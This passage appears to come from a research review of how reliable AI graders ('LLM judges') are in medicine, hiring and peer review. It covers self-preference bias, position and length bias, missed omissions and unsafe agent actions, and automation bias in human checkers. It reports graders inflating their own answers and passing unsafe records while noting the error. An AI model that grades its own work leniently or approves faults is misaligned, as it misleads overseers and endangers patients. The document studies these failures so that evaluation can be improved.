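Pombal and colleagues tested their twelve models on code and formatting instructions, and also on HealthBench, a medical chatbot benchmark with 5,000 test cases and 48,562 human-written criteria. The criteria are weighted, and some are penalties that take points away from any answer that meets them. For the warfarin instructions, a penalty might be "tells the patient to take more than one tablet a day".

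No program can check such criteria, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference for each grader. No physician judged the answers for this comparison. For each grader and author, they subtracted the reference score from the grader's score. They then subtracted the grader's average difference across all twelve authors to remove its general leniency.

Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points out of 100, the basis for the paper's claim that the bias skews scores "by up to 10 points". GPT-5 came next with 4.6 points. The other ten models ranged from −2.1 to +2.6, and five of them marked themselves down. The table adds these deviations to the reference scores to show what seven of the author models would have scored with Gemma 3 4B and with GPT-5 as the grader.

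| Author | Reference score | Gemma 3 4B as grader | GPT-5 as grader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.5 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 65.7 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 |

Gemma 3 4B rated its own answers level with GPT-5's, which were 23 points better by the reference. When GPT-5 was the grader, it kept first place and its lead grew from 8 points to 14. Gemma's scores could badly mislead someone choosing a medical chatbot, and GPT-5's could mislead them somewhat. However, Gemma was also the least accurate of the twelve graders, and six others overrated its answers by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference doesn't explain all of the extra credit it gave itself.

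Using a panel of five models as the reference could overstate or understate GPT-5's bias. GPT-5 wrote the best answers, and it may sometimes have been right about them when the panel was wrong. But the panel included GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, which may share GPT-5's leniency. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models', a ratio of 1.54. Removing GPT-oss-120B from the panel raised the ratio to 1.67. Both ratios are far below the ratio of 20 on code. Only verdicts from physicians could show how much of GPT-5's extra leniency toward its own answers is real.

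Pombal and colleagues also used a regression on about 212,000 verdicts to estimate which criteria make self-preference worse. In their abstract, they highlight penalty criteria, communication and emergency referrals. Beyond its effect on other models' answers, a penalty criterion multiplied the odds that a grader would overrate its own answer by only 1.08. The factor was 2.2 for emergency referrals (interval 1.2 to 3.9) and 6.5 for communication, but the interval for communication runs from 1.1 to 38, so the true effect could be small. The emergency result is the most worrying because those criteria concern whether a patient is told to seek urgent care.

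### Clinical documents in three formats

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six graders on documents based on routine records at a German university hospital, whereas HealthBench tests chatbot answers. Clinicians had already rated all the documents. The graders were open-weight models of the kind a European hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. The researchers tested each grader with a plain prompt, one with detailed rules and one with worked examples, and also combined three of the graders in a committee.

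The table shows agreement measured with Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but is more stable when one verdict is rare. The ranges cover all graders and prompts.

| Format and documents | Number | Clinicians with one another | Graders with clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pointwise, report summaries | 105 | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Pointwise, nursing summaries | 97 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
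| Pass or fail, sections of patient letters | 710 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Pairwise, discharge summaries | 35 pairs | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

Pairwise grading did worst, but each format used different documents, so the discharge summaries used for it may have been harder to judge. No prompt improved all three formats for any grader. The detailed rules, which came from the clinicians' training material, made pointwise scores less accurate for every model. In the pass-or-fail format, the grader that detected the most errors agreed least with the oncologists because it also raised many false alarms.

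In the pointwise format, graders often gave different scores even though agreement was high. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the clinicians with gpt-oss-120b, using the worked examples, 57% of the ratings changed category. The agreement coefficient can still be high because it gives partial credit for scores that are close. On a five-point scale, a score that is one point off earns 1 − (1/4)² of the credit, or about 94%.

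Most of these changes went in one direction. The grader overrated the accuracy of report summaries by 0.66 points on average and of nursing summaries by 0.56. If a hospital required a 4 for accuracy, many summaries that clinicians rated 3 could pass. The grader also rated the report summaries 1.3 points too high for succinctness and underrated thoroughness in both collections.

Pakull and colleagues suggest that this pattern fits a length bias, since a grader that rates texts as succinct but not thorough may favour longer ones. But they did not vary the length, and the grader may just have applied the criteria differently from the clinicians. The pointwise results also can't show whether the grader favours any author, because one model, Qwen 3 235B, wrote all the summaries. The leniency isn't universal. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model-based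 graders in healthcare, describes an English-language study by Croxford and colleagues in which the median difference between a grader's scores and clinicians' was zero.

### Position and authorship in the discharge summaries

In the pairwise test, graders compared a human-written discharge summary with one by Qwen 3 235B, in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the grader. MedGemma 27B, the only grader with extra medical training, changed its verdict most often. It matched the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. All the graders were less accurate when the human-written summary came second, although for gpt-oss-120b the difference was only two points.

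Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every grader favoured the model-written summary. Part of their evidence is that verdicts flipped "toward" the model's text far more often than toward the human's (32% against 2% for MedGemma). But a grader whose verdict flips when the order is swapped has chosen each text once. If the human-written summary came first in the initial comparison, as the accuracy figures imply, a flip toward the model's text means the grader picked the first position both times. The 32% would then measure position bias and would be little evidence that the grader prefers model-written text.

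Over the five criteria, clinicians chose the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the model-written one 7.4%, and called the rest ties. Given worked examples, gpt-oss-120b also preferred the human-written summary, but less strongly, choosing it 66.3% of the time and the model-written one 33.7%. A bias towards model-written text could explain the weaker preference, but so could frequent guessing, which pulls any preference towards 50%. Replacing the clinicians with this grader changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons, with an interval from 27% to 58%. On clinical utility, it changed the winner in 19 of the 35 pairs.

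A grader may also mark down human-written notes for a reason unrelated to style. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks each statement in a hospital summary against the patient's record. VeriFact often labelled doctors' statements "Not Supported" because the doctors had mentioned details missing from the record. A model that drafts only from the record can't add such details, so its text would pass more easily even if the grader had no self-preference.

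### Résumés

A clinic can have a doctor read every letter the grader flags, but an employer rarely takes a second look at the applicants it screened out. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether graders favour résumés that they helped to write. They started with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were in wide use. Several models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the applicant's, shown in random order.

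The researchers define the bias as the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the other text, after accounting for quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% in the major models when the other text was a human-written summary. A bias of 82% means the grader picks its own text 91% of the time. The researchers accounted for quality by running a regression on features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and by having 18 people judge 30 pairs each without knowing who wrote each text.

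Most of this bias seems to be a general preference for model-written text. GPT-4o's bias against human writers was over 80%, yet it showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries, by 69% against Llama 3.3 70B's and 28% against GPT-4o's. The controls for quality may also be incomplete, because word counts and measures of tone can't fully capture how much a very short summary leaves out. A quarter of the applicants had written fewer than 32 words, while the models had to write roughly 32 to 84.

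Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. For example, if applicants with human-written summaries had a 20% chance, those who used the employer's model would have a 25% to 32% chance. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

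These outcomes are simulated, and the real effects could be smaller. The graders compared two summaries of the same candidate without seeing a job description or the rest of the résumé. Real applicants also differ in experience, so style has less influence on the choice. Telling the grader to ignore a résumé's origin, or adding smaller models to form a majority vote, reduced the bias against human-written summaries by 17% to 63%.

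### Conference papers

Peer review provides evidence from real decisions. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had been written with a model's help. For most pairs, the rating was chosen by a person who may have used a model, so the study is more about assisted reviewers than model graders.

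At first, model-assisted reviewers appeared to favour model-assisted papers. The table shows how much higher they rated papers than other reviewers did at ICLR, one of the conferences, in 2024 and 2025. ICLR ratings run from 1 to 10.

| Comparison | Other papers | Model-assisted papers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All papers, adjusted for subject area | +0.25 | +0.63 | 0.38 |
| Both kinds of review of the same paper | +0.24 | +0.34 | 0.10 |
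| Accepted papers, adjusted for subject area | −0.05 | +0.08 | 0.13 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Most of the apparent favouritism disappears when two reviews of the same paper are compared, which holds its quality constant. Sharma and colleagues explain the rest of the gap by noting that model-assisted reviewers were lenient towards all weak papers, however they were written, and that model-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. Some doubt remains about papers of middling quality, where one analysis still found extra leniency of about half a point. The comparison within papers did not confirm this, but it included only 131 model-assisted papers in this range.

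The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews without human involvement. It gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Since Sharma and colleagues count any rating above 5 as support for acceptance, GPT-4o would have supported almost all the papers, including those that human reviewers rejected.

In *MMReview* (2025), a study of automated reviewing, models gave higher scores to longer manuscripts, and human scores did not rise in the same way. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers preferred model-written papers even though these were shorter than the human-written ones, so length can't explain that preference. When a model polished human-written papers in the same study, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase could get a borderline paper accepted, although some of it may have been deserved because polishing may have made the papers easier to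 read.

### Exam scripts and contracts

None of these studies graded exam scripts or legal documents, so any estimate for those is an extrapolation. Examiners usually mark scripts one at a time, which rules out the usual position bias. Students who draft coursework with the grader's model might gain an advantage, as the applicants in the résumé study did. But that study forced a choice between two texts, and self-preference tends to be stronger in that format. For contracts that a firm drafts and checks with the same model, the results on models' leniency towards their own faulty code may be a closer guide than the résumé study.

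An exam board could measure the effect by adapting the padding test for length bias. It would have a model reword scripts that examiners have already marked, without changing their content, and count how many cross the pass mark in each direction.

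## Do graders catch critical errors?

A grader with no position, length or self-preference bias could still approve an answer that recommends double the correct dose of a drug. But several clinical studies report close agreement between graders and doctors, which might suggest that graders rarely miss such errors.

### What the favourable results measure

Croxford and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini score summaries of patients' records on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Genovese and colleagues report that its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores (interval 0.772 to 0.854), and that it took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries rather than disagreement between raters. *Automating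 Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, which presents the same framework, uses the intraclass correlation as its primary outcome.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement across the whole range of quality, so it can stay high when a grader misses critical errors in a few summaries. Suppose clinicians score 100 summaries from 1 to 5 and give each score to 20 of them. Two of the summaries that they score 1 contain a critical error. A grader gives those two a 5 and matches the clinicians on the other 98. The intraclass correlation is about 0.92, even though the grader missed both critical errors.

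*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports figures closer to a detection rate. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 surgical patients sent a virtual assistant 1,285 questions and messages. Physicians sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant responded properly. The grader chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

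The physicians judged 357 of the responses incorrect, and the grader passed 35 of them, a miss rate of 9.8%. It also rejected 50 of the 928 correct responses, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The detection rate for incorrect responses is therefore 90.2%, which the paper calls "specificity". Its "sensitivity" of 94.6% is the share of correct responses that the grader accepted.

That is a strong result on real patients' questions, but "incorrect" covers much more than critical errors. It includes incomplete answers, needless advice to call an ambulance, and cases where the assistant found no information. A grader can easily spot a response that admits to having no answer, but may find it much harder to spot a wrong instruction about a blood thinner, and the published rates combine the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered both the assistant and the grader, so the 9.8% already includes any self-preference,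 but a hospital that changed either model would need to measure the rate again.

### A miss rate of 0.17% or 40%

The choice of denominator makes a large difference in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026). Three models answered simulated patients' questions about radiology reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (inaccurate or a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive). Radiologists then checked a random sample of 1,200.

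| Grader's score | Radiologists: 1 | Radiologists: 2 | Radiologists: 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **1 (inaccurate)** | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| **2 (incomplete)** | 0 | 16 | 88 | 104 |
| **3 (accurate)** | 2 | 10 | 1,067 | 1,079 |
| **Total** | 5 | 29 | 1,166 | 1,200 |

The paper reports a "negligible critical miss rate of 0.17%", which is the number of inaccurate answers that received the top score (two) divided by the total number of answers (1,200). But only five answers were inaccurate, so the miss rate is two out of five, or 40%.

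By the paper's calculation, even a grader that gave every answer a 3 would have a critical miss rate of just 0.42% and would agree with the radiologists more often than the real grader did (97.2% against 90.5%).

Five inaccurate answers are too few to estimate the grader's miss rate, which could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Including the incomplete answers gives a firmer estimate. The grader gave the top score to 12 of the 34 inaccurate or incomplete answers (35%, with an interval of roughly 21% to 52%). Its false-alarm rate was 8.5% (99 of 1,166).

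These figures may overstate the grader's performance. The radiologists first scored the answers independently, but a panel settled the disagreements after reading the grader's scores and explanations, which may have moved the final scores closer to the grader's. The table also leaves out any error that everyone overlooked.

A similar problem arises outside medicine. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Most feedback was valid, so their overall accuracy still looked high. The largest error in the estimated quality of a model's feedback was 17.6%. A majority vote reduced it only to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 graders objected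 reduced it to 2.8%.

### How planted-error tests work

Ordinary samples often contain too few critical errors to measure a grader's miss rate, so researchers plant them. They take a document they have checked, add one known error to a copy, and have the grader assess each version separately. Planting errors also saves them from reading thousands of sound documents to find a few bad ones.

The clean version is essential, because a grader that flags everything will "detect" every planted error. Paired discrimination measures how much more often a grader marks down the flawed version than the clean one. Suppose a grader flags 60 of 100 flawed documents and 40 of the 100 clean originals. The difference, written Δ, is 0.20, where 0 means that the error made no difference. Some researchers instead calculate the share of pairs in which the flawed version scores lower, counting ties as half. For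 yes-or-no verdicts, that share is

½ + Δ/2,

or 0.60 in this example, and a grader that can't tell the versions apart scores 0.50.

In the warfarin instructions, a researcher could add a second daily tablet to Text A or delete the sentence about the blood test. Graders respond very differently to added errors and omissions.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Some clinics use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the consultation. In three published audits of such notes, 54% to 86% of the errors were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders can find these omissions.

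The researchers first needed complete notes. They compared 98 clinician-written notes from public collections with the transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. They therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the note to match it. They then made 500 pairs, each with one planted error. The flawed note left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in 202. The main results cover 495 of these pairs, from 112 consultations.

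Fox and colleagues built eight simple graders from one GPT model by varying whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether the model answered once or eight times. Their paired discrimination (where 0.50 is chance) was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows three of the eight graders, followed by two methods that list the facts first.

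| Method | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy only, one verdict | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight verdicts | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight scores | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, separate calls | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
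| List and check, one call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

When asked about completeness, the graders flagged more notes of both kinds but were not much better at telling the two apart. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the grader to check. A grader can compare a wrong dose in the note with the transcript, but a missing allergy gives it nothing in the note to compare.

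The two better methods look for omissions by listing the facts in the transcript, such as an allergy to clindamycin, and checking the note for each one. The first uses separate calls to list the facts, grade their importance and check them, and flags a note if any critical fact is absent. It costs about $0.45 a note and names the missing fact. The second uses one prompt, written largely by an automatic optimiser, and lets the model reason. It costs about $0.05 a note but returns only a score, so a doctor would have to search the transcript for the omission.

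Giving an ordinary grader the list helps less than having it judge each fact separately. On a smaller set of pairs, including the list in the prompt raised the grader's discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63, while separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.79. More reasoning raised the same grader's discrimination from 0.57 to 0.67.

Detection also depends on how a system combines its verdicts. On that smaller set, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts into one score detected only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average.

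Even the better methods missed most omissions. The single call missed 63% of all omissions and 41% of those the benchmark rates as critical, while the separate calls missed 75% and 60%, respectively. When the note still mentioned the deleted fact under another heading, the single call detected four of 57 cases and the separate calls detected none. Some of those notes may be acceptable, since a doctor who reads to the end can often still find the fact. The separate calls were also poor at detecting invented findings, because an invention does not remove anything from the list. A clinic using that method would therefore need a second grader for accuracy.

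Fox works for Composo, which sells evaluation of AI systems, and one of the graders in the study is the team's own production grader. That grader did badly on omissions (0.52), so the study does little to promote it, but Composo could still profit from the methods that did better. The team has released its notes, prompts and verdicts for others to check. No outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as documentation failures, and a clinician may deliberately leave some facts out of a good short note.

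Other evidence supports the finding that graders miss omissions more often than additions. When Fox and colleagues used a Gemini model, two of the eight designs showed the same difference, although one of the two then detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five graders assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The graders' labels matched clinicians' labels 95% of the time for inappropriate content but 68% of the time for missing content. Physicians also miss planted errors, though one study found that they missed omissions about as often as other errors.

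### Faulty actions in health records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents looking up test results and placing orders in a simulated hospital system. From 193 correct records, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight kinds of error. Six open-weight graders assessed the correct and faulty records separately, with varying amounts of information. The table shows average results when graders were prompted to check each step. Discrimination is given as Δ, which is zero at chance.

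| What the grader sees | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Health-record data as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A grader can't detect a fault that changes nothing the grader sees. But graders that saw only the final answer did no better when the fault changed that answer, and they rejected over half the correct records. A grader can't tell that an agent misreported a potassium level, for example, unless it has the real level. Adding the data that the health record returned raised average discrimination by 0.39 over the actions alone and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

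Showing graders the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to detect. Graders sometimes identified the error in their explanation but still gave a "safe" verdict. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine stated that the reported value contradicted the record.

Ghafouri also wrote a conventional program that applies fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory check before certain orders. The next table compares its detection rates with those of a majority vote of the six graders, which were given all the information.

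| Planted fault | Number | Rule-based checker | Majority of graders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Missing order reported as placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
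| **All faults** | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Flagging every record that either the checker or the majority rejected raised detection to 97%. For seven of the eight kinds of fault, one of the two methods caught every case, so the roughly dozen remaining misses must all be misreported values, about a fifth of the faults of that kind.

The 97% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, and several rules check for exactly the kinds of fault planted. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the combination, and the correct records can't provide a fair one because Ghafouri chose them partly for passing the checker. The checker flagged 25% of the agents' 1,260 original runs, good and bad. It flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's own scoring program accepted, and all nine lacked a necessary test result.

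Graders seem much better at noticing a skipped test here than a missing fact in the study by Fox and colleagues. They can probably tell from the task and the order which test to look for, much as they could from a list of facts. But the detection rate overstates their skill. On average, individual graders flagged 95% of the records with a skipped test, but their discrimination for this fault was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct records.

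The study gives only weak evidence about critical errors. Ghafouri assigned four levels of potential harm by rule, and no clinicians reviewed them. Only 12 faults reached the top level, nine of them wrong doses. With all the information available, five of the six graders caught all 12. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the nine dose errors, each a tenfold overdose, despite its extra medical training. No misreported value reached the top level, although a clinician might consider a false potassium reading just as dangerous.

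### Bias on top of misses

The three biases can't explain most of these misses. Graders in the Fox and Ghafouri studies assessed one document at a time, so the order of two competing texts could not matter. Deleting a fact shortens a note slightly, so a preference for longer text would have helped graders mark the flawed version down. Ghafouri found that graders appeared to favour agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the type of fault.

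Bias can still make graders miss more errors. In the earlier model of a pass mark, bias that raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations would increase the miss rate from 63% to 74%. Even without bias, a 63% miss rate is far too high for a clinic to rely on the grader.

### From planted errors to natural ones

The two versions of a document differ only in the planted error, so a large difference in verdicts shows that the grader can respond to that error, and if the verdicts don't differ, the grader is missing it. Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing graders and prompts, but they don't give the miss rate for natural errors, which come in a different mix. For example, the graders' 87% majority detection rate depends on misreported values making up one in seven of the planted errors. If they made up half of an agent's real errors, the rate would be about 65%, even if the graders detected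 each kind of error as often as they do now.

Fox and colleagues tested how well their results carried over to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. An earlier audit had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. With the settings from the planted-error test, the single call detected 85% of the notes with omissions, up from 37% in that test, but its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 44%. For the separate calls, detection rose from 25% to 52% and false alarms from 3% to 22%. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones, so both methods flagged far more of them. Some of the false alarms may have been omissions that the audit missed.

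The single call detected 32% with a false-alarm rate of 5% after the researchers reset its pass mark on the real notes. The best of the eight simple graders detected 30% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Listing the facts therefore roughly halved the false alarms on real notes but hardly increased detection. A clinic that used the pass mark from the planted-error test would have sent nearly half of its apparently sound notes to a doctor.

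Planted errors can also be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. A detection rate measured on planted errors would not cover the mistakes a grader shares with the model that wrote the text, such as misreading the same order, so someone still has to read a sample of the documents the grader passed.

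## Why must human reviewers be blinded, and how reliable are they?

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. A doctor who re-reads the warfarin instructions knowing that the grader passed them is therefore more likely to pass them too, whether the grader was right or wrong. If the hospital is using that doctor to check the grader, the grader will look more accurate than it is.

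### Higher agreement with an unchanged grader

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions change people's labels. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers treated the majority's labels as correct and scored each model against them using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds.

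| Who supplied the "true" labels | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People working alone | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People shown that model's labels | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Each model's labels were the same in both rows, so the entire gain came from a change in people's answers. When GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the screen, the five readers unanimously endorsed 38% of them, compared with 8% when readers worked without suggestions. Readers who saw suggestions also felt more confident but worked no faster.

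Themes are a matter of interpretation, and the suggestions may have helped readers notice some they would otherwise have missed. Part of the extra agreement could therefore be extra accuracy, but we can't tell from the experiment how much. Similarly, if a hospital shows its reviewers the grader's scores and agreement is high, it won't know whether the grader is good or the reviewers are deferring to it.

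A much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a milder effect. Two people checked a model's emotion labels on 40 passages, then labelled passages without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. Two people are too few to rule out a large effect.

Effort was also a concern in *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that help to detect industrial defects. The researchers considered blind scoring but judged it too laborious. Instead, five experts reviewed GPT-5's grading of 370 answers. They saw its score and explanation, marked whether they agreed ("y" or "n"), and gave a reason only if they disagreed. To reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, the researchers chose experts who had not helped to write the questions. That doesn't stop the experts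 from anchoring on GPT-5's score.

Asking for reasons only after a disagreement also makes agreement the easier choice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures but presented them as an AI system's. People who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right figures.

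The type of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. They could find the first two kinds by matching numbers, but had to understand the rules to find the third. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and people sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Since everyone saw suggestions, Beck and colleagues couldn't measure how many of these errors people would have missed without them.

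### Clinicians given wrong advice

Professional training doesn't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect help that the other physicians got from correct recommendations.

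*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that experience offers some protection against automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

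| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study had no readings without AI, a limitation the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging also notes. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, which would exaggerate the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the percentages may not carry over to practice.

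In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

These 14 cases are the closest parallel to a grader's passed pile, because the machine has flagged nothing and the person must decide whether to believe it. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the grader flagged 10 of the 20 critical errors and passed the other 10. If a doctor re-read the whole passed pile and caught errors at the same rates as these readers, the doctor would find about seven of the 10 (71%) without seeing the grader's verdict, but only about four (39%) after seeing it. The hospital would then estimate the grader's detection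 rate as 10 out of 17 (59%) with a blinded doctor and 10 out of 14 (71%) with an unblinded one, when the true rate is 50%.

Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly marked as suspicious, up from 21% without its help, whereas deferring to the system would have made them do worse. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that people may dismiss a machine's false alarms. But both the drop and this improvement would also appear if the readers had become less likely to recall anyone for further tests, and all of them did the unaided round first.

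Other studies also suggest that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. In a Milan study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's output and the notes of those who had not. This is reassuring about ordinary consultations, but similar notes on average don't show what doctors do when the output is wrong.

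### A blinded design

In blinded re-review, human reviewers judge a text without seeing the grader's verdict. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used three raters who did not know which model had helped produce a text or what score the grader had given it.

1. Write down what counts as a critical error, with examples, before anyone reads a document. Otherwise readers may adjust the definition to fit what they find.
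2. Draw documents at random from both the flagged pile and the passed pile. Someone who will not read them keeps the list of which came from where.
3. Remove the grader's score and explanation, the name of the model that wrote the document, and any file name or highlighting that would reveal the pile.
4. Mix the documents together and shuffle them, with a different order for each reader.
5. Have two people read every document independently, with the source material beside it. Without the doctor's order, nobody can tell that two warfarin tablets a day is wrong.
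6. Send disagreements to a third expert, the adjudicator, who also decides without seeing the grader's verdict.
7. Only then match the human verdicts to the grader's, and weight the results by the size of each pile.

Agreement on what counts as critical is poor without a written definition. When Fox and colleagues asked two models how serious omissions from clinical notes were, the models' agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With written rules, kappa was 0.66, although a different pair of models graded a different set of items. Two clinicians, one of them blinded and independent of the study, each graded a separate set of findings. Their grades matched those assigned under the rules on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away. But with only three grades, a one-grade difference can decide whether an error counts as critical.

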